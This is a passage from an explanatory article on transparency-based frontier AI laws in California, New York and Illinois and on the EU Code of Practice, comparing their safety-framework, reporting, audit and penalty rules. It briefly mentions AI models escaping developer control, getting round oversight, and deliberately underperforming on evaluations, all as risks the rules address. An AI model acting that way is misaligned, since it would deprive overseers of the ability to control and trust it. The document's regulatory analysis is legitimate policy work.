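# Transparency-only frontier AI laws and compliance by publishing a safety framework

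## What is a transparency-only AI law, and why did legislators choose it?

A transparency-only AI law requires a developer to publish and report on its safety practices but does not specify which practices are good enough. California enacted the first such law for the largest AI developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on September 29, 2025. New York has since adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois followed in 2026. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models covers many of the same topics but specifies more of what a developer's safety practices should include.

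These laws cover a narrow class of harm. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Job losses and biased decisions fall outside this definition.

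### The basic terms

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The text of SB 53, available in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. When the law passed, San Francisco Public Press counted five companies that it covered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

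The central document is the safety framework, a developer's published plan for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risk. Frameworks typically rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises extra safeguards. In early 2025, for example, Anthropic promised to apply a stricter package of safeguards, called ASL-3, if a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate-level technical background to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Anthropic warned that February that its next model might well need the package. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic both wrote the threshold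 and judged its own model against it, as developers usually do.

A developer publishes a transparency report, often called a system card or model card, when it releases a model. The report summarises the risk assessments the developer carried out for that model, whereas the framework describes what the developer intends to do with its models in general.

### Four kinds of rule

Suppose a state wants developers to find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. It could write the rule in at least four ways.

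A pure disclosure rule would require the developer to publish whatever testing it did. A company that ran no tests would comply by saying so. Under a plan-and-follow rule, the developer would have to write down how it tests for biological risk and what it does when a model scores too high, then follow that plan. Skipping a test in the plan would be a violation. Under a state-set standard, the state would decide what is required. It might specify a set of laboratory questions and a score above which safeguards become compulsory, or it might require only that the model give novices no meaningful help and leave the developer to prove that it doesn't. Under a licensing rule, the developer could not release the model until an agency had reviewed the evidence and approved the release.

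Scholars call the plan-and-follow approach management-based regulation. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) defines it as requiring firms to evaluate the risks their business creates and develop a plan for managing them, sometimes with approval from the government or an outside certifier. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese and Lazer examined cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection and concluded that the approach can work. They did not think it was easy for the state, because regulators have to intervene at several stages of a firm's production process.

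SB 53 combines disclosure with plan-and-follow. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, cybersecurity and the use of models inside the company. The label "transparency-only" is slightly inaccurate because the requirement to "comply with" the framework makes a company's promises legally binding, with a civil penalty for breaking them. The label still fits in that the law lists the topics but leaves their content to the company. On biological weapons, for example, a developer must describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but SB 53 names no test, pass mark or safeguard, and no agency has to approve the plan.

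That might demand little. In its analysis of the final bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes the duty as explaining "whether and how" developers assess and manage catastrophic risk. The operative text has only "how", but a company could presumably still describe its approach to outside assessors by writing that it uses none.

### From voluntary promises to SB 53

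Developers were writing safety frameworks well before any legislature required them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 proposal by researchers, had already concluded that self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient for frontier models. It set out options from voluntary certification through penalties to licensing.

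At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments got 16 companies to agree on a common outline. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out the terms. Each company would publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable without mitigation. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model at all. The signatories also accepted that both companies and outsiders need usable thresholds, and that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". SB 53 has no equivalent sentence, but the Seoul commitments were voluntary, and a company that ignored them faced no fine.

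California's first attempt at a binding law went well beyond disclosure. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models above the same computing threshold that also cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and set auditing standards. The state would have set the safety standard, though in loose terms that depended heavily on the word "unreasonable".

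Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied stringent standards to even basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules that were based on empirical analysis of where the technology was heading and could keep pace with it.

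Very little of this is an argument for disclosure over standards. Newsom wrote in the same message that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. His main objection was to which models SB 1047 covered. If anything, that objection applies more strongly to SB 53, which keeps the computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold for its main duties. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups raised it against SB 53 in 2025, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. Politics probably explains more of the shift. San Francisco Public Press reported that 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition to SB 1047, and the AI policy publication Transformer, in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, attributed the veto to industry pressure.

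After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a working group on frontier models. The group's California Report (Bommasani et al., June 2025) endorsed no particular bill. It proposed a principle of "trust but verify", under which the state relies on developers' knowledge of their own models and independent parties have the means to check what developers claim. The report based this principle largely on the history of industries that had abused such trust. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research but cultivated doubt in public, and oil companies modelled global warming fairly accurately but called the science uncertain. Because "transparency alone is insufficient", the report recommended outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers alongside publication.

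Wiener took up the report within weeks. On July 9, 2025, he amended his SB 53, which until then had dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, to require companies to publish safety protocols. His office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the change as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law and making competition between them fairer. The bill left out SB 1047's full-shutdown requirement, which critics had called technically infeasible, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

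It then shrank. The Assembly committee listed the changes that legislators had made to address opponents' concerns:

- They dropped the independent audits that would have begun in 2030.
- They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.
- They replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's scope with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.
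- They kept risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. Summaries go in confidence to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).
- They narrowed incident reporting, so that theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, counts only if it leads to death or injury.

Nobody has said publicly who asked for which deletion. Wiener's spokesman told San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, and that Anthropic had given technical assistance. The office said it was unable to answer questions about individual edits. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they signed up to the EU's code or to a safety agreement with a federal agency.

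Of these losses, the audits matter most because they would have provided much of the verification. Transformer observed that without them, catching a company that broke its own policy would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor. In the announcement from the Office of the Governor of California (2025), the working group's leaders welcomed the law in seemingly careful terms, saying it "moves us towards" their principles.

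### The case for disclosure

The case for a transparency-only law begins with the argument that legislators are badly placed to say how developers should improve when they can't see what developers do now. Bommasani and colleagues argued that developers know the most about what their models can do and how they might go wrong, and that much of this information stays inside the company. They cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of major developers, on which companies averaged 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they did to reduce them.

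Detailed rules also become outdated quickly in this field. The science of testing models was "nascent and ad hoc", in the California Report's words, with no common standards for measuring how much a model adds to a person's abilities. A legislature that wrote a biological-weapons test into statute in 2024 might well have chosen a poor one and been stuck with it. This is a good reason to keep tests out of statutes, but a weaker reason to have no standards at all, because a regulator can revise its rules more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) likewise argues that agencies could set standards through a formal process, drawing on the best practices that companies' own commitments had revealed.

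Legislators also faced what the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that the working group relied on, calls the evidence dilemma. Lawmakers who act early may impose measures that turn out useless, and those who wait for proof may act too late. Disclosure rules let them do something in the meantime. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsoring groups, called this "evidence-generating policy". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) gave the same rationale a year after the law passed and described SB 53 as a critical first step that should not be the last. The argument depends on what companies write, because later legislators can't learn from a framework that reveals nothing about a developer's tests or thresholds.

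Supporters also stressed how little the law would burden developers. Wiener called the bill "very light touch", and Anthropic told the Assembly committee that it would formalise what Anthropic and many of its competitors already did. That would mean the law changed little when it took effect, but Anthropic argued that it would prevent backsliding, since competition could otherwise tempt developers to cut their safety and disclosure programmes. Legislators also found that publishing a framework was already industry best practice, but that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient".

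On its face, SB 53 seems unlikely to close that gap, because a company can satisfy a law without required content by publishing an empty document. Suppose a company promises in its framework to "assess biological risk as appropriate" and adds that it "may consider additional safeguards". The framework would address the topic, but no outsider could tell whether the company had kept its word. Such hedged commitments also carry much less legal risk than a promise to run a named test before every release, which a developer can break and be penalized for. Coglianese and Lazer had pointed out the underlying difficulty two decades earlier, writing that under management-based regulation it is often unclear what counts as "good management".

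Some pressures encourage companies to promise more. Journalists and rivals can compare frameworks, and Transformer suggested that courts might one day use published policies to decide what counts as reasonable care in AI development, though a cautious company lawyer could see that as another reason to promise less. The legislators who passed SB 53 acknowledged in its findings that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but they did not include a general duty to take such care.

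## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws require?

The Future of Privacy Forum noted that Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, and New York and Illinois have since used it as one. In March 2026, New York replaced most of its own, stricter bill with California's wording. That July, Illinois enacted a close copy and added a yearly outside audit. The three laws now share their thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and list of topics that a safety framework must cover.

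### Who and what SB 53 covers

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025). The statute (reproduced in AGORA) counts later fine-tuning towards the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a company can become a frontier developer by continuing to train a model that started below it.

Affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million test, so a small laboratory inside a large group can qualify as a large frontier developer. A company whose revenue falls to $500 million or less loses that status the following year.

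To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also be "foreseeable and material", and the developer must "materially contribute" to the harm by working on, storing, using or releasing the model. The only crimes that count, apart from cyberattacks, are murder, assault, extortion and theft.

Financial losses meet the definition only if a single incident reaches $1 billion, so a hundred unrelated thefts of $20 million each would not qualify. Damage to intangible property counts towards the $1 billion, but a fall in the value of shares does not. The statute also excludes information publicly available in much the same form from a source other than another AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to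 the harm.

### What a framework must contain

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics:

1. building national, international and industry-consensus standards into the framework;
2. setting capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards in light of those assessments;
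4. reviewing the assessments, and the adequacy of the safeguards, when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, including what triggers an update and when a changed model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from tampering or theft, by insiders as well as outsiders;
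8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. running the company so that staff actually carry out these processes;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

The law lets the developer set the level of safety on every topic. Under the first topic, for example, a developer must describe its approach to incorporating standards, but the law does not name any standard that it must incorporate. The word "adequacy" in the fourth topic comes closest to a test of quality, but the developer decides what is adequate.

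The statute sets a minimum standard for frameworks, though probably a low one. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so a page of general principles might not qualify. The penalty clause covers failure to publish a "compliant document", so a developer can't leave out a topic because it finds it awkward. It is unclear how much procedure a document needs before it counts as a protocol.

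### Following the framework and changing it

A company violates the law if it fails to follow its framework, and the Attorney General does not have to show that anyone was hurt. But the company can change the framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", and it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change. No agency approves the change, and the law does not prohibit a company from weakening its safeguards. The law also sets no standard for the justification, so a company could presumably write that its competitors had already released similar models.

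On a literal reading, the 30-day deadline would let a developer raise a threshold it found inconvenient, release a model under the new version the next day and explain the change four weeks later. A lawyer for the state could reply that the developer must comply with the framework on its website, because the sentence that creates the duty to comply also requires the developer to publish the framework it follows. Under either reading, the developer would have to publish a transparency report on release day describing the steps it had taken to fulfil the framework, which would make the change harder to hide.

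### The transparency report

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report contains seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items concerns catastrophic risk, and most already appear on ordinary product pages.

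Large frontier developers must also include summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to fulfil the framework for that model. A system card that contains this information satisfies the duty. The statute encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these reports.

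A developer has to publish a report when it releases a model to third parties. It doesn't have to if it uses the model only internally, or if it shares the model with outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or test it.

A separate rule bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from misstating their compliance with their frameworks. The rule is not limited to the required documents, so it appears to cover interviews and blog posts too. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

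### What the public does not see

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 does not provide for routine checks of the redactions. A company that called its test results a trade secret would have to state that reason publicly, but no official would automatically see the results.

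The public does not see the summaries on internal deployment. Developers may use a powerful model internally well before they release it, when no transparency report is due yet. SB 53 therefore requires large frontier developers to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. Because the clause covers "any" assessment but does not require one, a developer must carry one out only if its framework commits it to do so.

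Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and California's public records law does not apply to them. The statute allows the agency to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but does not give it the same permission for the summaries. From 2027 Cal OES must also produce a yearly anonymised report, but only on incidents. The state may therefore hold the best evidence about risks inside the companies without a clear way to share it with legislators.

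### The penalty in California

Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The text doesn't define what counts as one violation, so it is unclear whether a developer that skipped a promised test on five models has committed one violation or five.

SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also publish the basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid false statements.

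### How New York's law changed

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set a loose safety standard. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it had to implement appropriate safeguards against such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model that committed a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model, except to develop or evaluate it, so the ban would have covered much internal deployment.

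A developer's written protocol also had to describe "reasonable protections and procedures" that, if successfully carried out, would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm. Publishing a weak plan would arguably have broken the law. SB 53 has no such requirement.

Governor Kathy Hochul wanted New York's RAISE Act to be closer to California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's before she and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, reached a compromise. The law firm Davis Polk explained that she signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature pass the agreed amendments. She signed those amendments on March 27, 2026.

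*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes Hochul's stated objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This is a fair complaint about the "unreasonable risk" standard, because a developer could not easily predict which risks a court would consider unreasonable. But the amendments dropped that standard rather than clarifying it, and made the list of things developers must write about more specific.

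A comparison of the June bill with the amending act, which the New York State Senate (2026) published as Senate Bill 8828, shows what else disappeared:

- The duty to record tests and results in enough detail for a third party to replicate the testing.
- State officials' right to see the protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law requires.
- The Attorney General's express power to seek a court order as well as a fine.
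- Fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The maximums are now $1 million and $3 million.
- Coverage of cheaper models that a developer makes by distillation, which means using a larger model to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

The amendments changed which companies bear the main duties. The June bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, whereas the amended Act uses California's revenue test. A start-up that had spent $200 million on training but had few customers would have faced the full set of duties under the June bill, but faces only the basic ones now. The amendments did not remove an audit requirement, because the June text had none.

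The June bill prohibited only knowing falsehoods and misleading omissions in or about the required documents. The amended version's rule on false statements is not limited to those documents and does not require knowledge, although it has California's good-faith exception.

### What New York adds to California's text

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks that New York and California require as identical. They cover the same ten topics, but New York's wording is slightly different because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A statement that a company will assess biological risk as appropriate would be hard to call detailed. The Act doesn't define "in detail", but the phrase may be the best tool in any of the three laws against a vague framework.

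New York's Act also creates an office that could define them. The office is within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers, and can adopt rules "as needed" to implement the law. It may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks or provide information after an incident. Cal OES can adopt regulations accepting federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's, but as Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out, it has no broad authority to make rules.

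The office could therefore probably specify how much detail a framework needs, or require developers to publish more about their tests. Its power to require safeguards is much more doubtful. In September 2026, Governor Hochul said that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. But the additional requirements mentioned in the rulemaking section all concern reporting and publication, and the amended Act does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. A kill-switch rule would seem to need new legislation or a broad reading of "safety and transparency".

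New York's other addition bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, contacts and major owners, and includes nothing about the model. This isn't a safety licence, because the Act doesn't give the office a power to refuse a filing on the grounds that a model is dangerous. A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership or other reported facts change, and faces a penalty of $1,000 a day if it fails to file.

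New York's rules on internal deployment are a little firmer than California's. Large developers must submit summaries every three months unless the DFS office agrees to a different schedule, and the office may share the summaries with other government bodies. Davis Wright Tremaine advised large developers to consider negotiating a less frequent schedule. From 2028, the office's yearly report to the governor and legislative leaders can include any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety, subject to limits for trade secrets and security.

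New York's main civil penalties, like California's, apply only to large frontier developers, though Davis Wright Tremaine lists them among the provisions for all frontier developers. The codified law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. By mid-November 2026 the DFS office, operating as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, had opened registration, and Attorney General Letitia James had announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

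### Illinois and the outside audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act repeats California's ten topics and its softer instruction to describe how a developer "approaches" them. It takes its filing system from New York, along with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also requires developers to provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, so outsiders can check claims about models more easily.

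The Act's main departure is its audit requirement. A large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the Act's framework and transparency rules, then publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Those rules include the duty to follow the framework, so the auditor must check whether the company met its own commitments. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether those commitments were adequate, so a company with modest ones could pass every year.

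Most of the Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explained. The framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028, but a company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) groups transparency reports with the 2028 duties, but the Act doesn't give them a later start date. During 2027, a developer must therefore summarise the assessments it made under its framework, even though Illinois doesn't yet require it to have one. This matters little in practice because California already requires a framework.

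### A worked example

Suppose a company begins training a model in 2026, earns $600 million that year, and releases the model in all three states in March 2027. Training the model took 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold. The company becomes a large frontier developer by January 1, 2027, two months before the release.

By then it must have a framework on its website that covers the ten topics in the detail New York requires. It must also have filed disclosure statements with the DFS office and with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Illinois law, and have paid its share of both agencies' costs. On or before release day, it must publish a transparency report with the seven basic items and the four summaries, in the machine-readable form Illinois requires.

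After the release it must:

- send all three states a summary of any assessment of risk from internal deployment every three months, unless another schedule applies;
- review the framework at least once a year, and publish any material change and its justification within 30 days;
- publish a new transparency report for each substantially modified version of the model;
- renew its Illinois filing every year and its New York filing every two years, or sooner if the reported facts change;
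- report critical safety incidents to each state;
- keep unredacted copies of its published documents for five years;
- publish a framework under the Illinois law and hire an auditor from 2028, and publish each audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

None of the three states has to approve the release. If the company's own tests found that the model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon, the company would have to summarise that result in its transparency report, subject to redaction. These laws would require it to hold the model back only if its framework committed it to doing so. New York's June 2025 bill would probably have prohibited the release unless safeguards reduced the risk to a reasonable level.

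If the company published no framework, and courts treated this as a single first violation in each state, it would face at most $2 million in penalties in 2027, or about 0.3% of its $600 million revenue. If its revenue were $400 million, it would not need to produce a framework, risk summaries or filings, but it would have to publish the seven basic items, report incidents and avoid false statements.

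The laws differ mainly in their timing, their administration and the checks they place on developers:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
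| Administered by | Cal OES | Office within the DFS | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Power to add reporting rules | No general power | Yes | None in the Act |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or another schedule agreed with the agency |
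| Ownership filing and fees | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed yearly |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty for main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

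## How much of a safety framework's content does the EU Code of Practice set?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets much more of a safety framework's content than the state laws do. Companies that sign it must cover four named risks, gather particular kinds of evidence and normally bring in outside evaluators, but they still decide how much risk is acceptable. They send most of what they write to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and publish at most a summary.

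### A binding Act and a voluntary Code

The Code is based on the EU AI Act, whose duties bind developers whether or not they sign the Code. Article 53 of the Act requires companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market to produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 54 requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU. Article 55, on safety, applies only to models with "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

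Systemic risk is broader than SB 53's catastrophic risk. It covers any risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market because of either a model's reach or harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum death toll or financial loss. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it has no revenue test.

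The safety framework comes from the Code, which turns the Act's short duties into procedures. Article 55 doesn't mention one. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, endorsed it on August 1, 2025. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes it as an "adequate voluntary tool" for showing compliance and offers signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other routes. Signing does not guarantee that a company is safe from penalties, because under the Code's opening terms, following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

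A company that refuses to sign the Code must show the AI Office how its own measures meet the Act's requirements, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). The firm thought the Office might, for practical reasons, expect standards comparable to the Code's, although holding a non-signatory to the Code itself would undermine the Code's voluntary status. A company that refuses therefore doesn't have to follow the Code's procedures, but it still has all its duties under Article 55.

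### From the framework to the release decision

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

The first commitment is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The framework must set out:

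- when the company will run extra, lighter tests during a model's life;
- its criteria for acceptable risk, and the safeguards it would need at each level of risk;
- a forecast of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead;
- who is responsible for managing the risks, and how the company will update the document.

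SB 53 does not require a forecast. Under the Code of Practice, the company must give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of approving it.

The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, going "beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever developers of these models accept as the best available method. A research group could therefore raise the standard by publishing a better test, even if no company had adopted it yet. The glossary also defines "appropriate", which appears throughout the chapter, as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. This gives the AI Office a basis for argument, though competent lawyers could still disagree about almost any case.

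At least once a year, a signatory must also assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed the framework, listing "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence". California requires a yearly review but no such list. The Code doesn't require the signatory to send this assessment to the AI Office, which would apparently have to ask for it.

**Identifying risks.** Under the second commitment, every signatory must consider four risks: attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. SB 53 has rough equivalents for all of these except manipulation. Each signatory must also search for other risks, using examples such as child sexual abuse material,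 damage to democratic processes and the concentration of power. It decides which of these other risks are systemic for its model and how many scenarios to write for each.

The third commitment requires the company to collect outside information about each risk, such as research literature and records of past incidents, and to test the model with "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. The company must then work out how the harm could come about, estimate its probability and severity, and keep monitoring the model after release.

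The company chooses the tests, but an appendix sets conditions on their quality. Other researchers should be able to reproduce the results. Testers must try to draw out as much of the model's ability as a relevant attacker could, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They also need enough time, and the appendix suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The resulting risk estimate can be as loose as a one-word score such as "moderate".

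Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A company can go without them if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when it assesses the risk. It can also skip them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model, which requires, among other things, that it score no higher on relevant benchmarks.

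A model released before the chapter was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference without having gone through the Code's process, if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This probably makes little difference for the most advanced models, since developers usually release them because they score higher than the previous ones.

After release, signatories must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't take legal action against evaluators who follow the chapter's conditions, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. This may inform the public more than anything else in the chapter, because the evaluators, unlike the AI Office, can publish what they find.

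The fourth commitment, deciding whether the risk is acceptable, matters most for judging how much of a framework's content the Code sets. For each of the four named risks, a signatory must define "systemic risk tiers", the Code's version of capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The signatory must also justify how its use of the tiers keeps risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case tests miss something or safeguards fail.

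Under the Code, a company may "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it has found the risks acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. SB 53 has no such rule. But the Code does not say what level of risk is acceptable, so one company could accept a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a disaster and another could insist on one in a million. Both would have followed the steps, and to challenge the first company, the AI Office would have to argue that the company's criteria were not "appropriate".

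The fifth commitment requires safeguards to withstand attempts to trick or retrain the model. The chapter lists eight examples of safeguards, such as filtering training data and limiting access to vetted users, but requires none of them.

The sixth commitment, on cybersecurity, comes closer to a state-set standard. Each company defines its own security goal, but it must at least include protection against insiders and outside groups without state backing. The glossary describes these outside groups as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. Unlike SB 53, the Code also prescribes specific measures in an appendix, including multi-factor authentication, a register of every device that stores the model's weights, and background checks on staff with access to them. A company can substitute another measure only if it achieves the same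 objective.

### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

The seventh commitment creates the Model Report, a confidential document about a particular model's risks and safeguards. It goes to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, with redactions only where national security laws require them. It must include:

- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
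- all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, and how the company ran and scored the tests;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows;
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The random sample requirement is small but useful. A company can summarise a test flatteringly, but an official who reads the model's actual answers has some chance of noticing. The Office can also ask for more samples.

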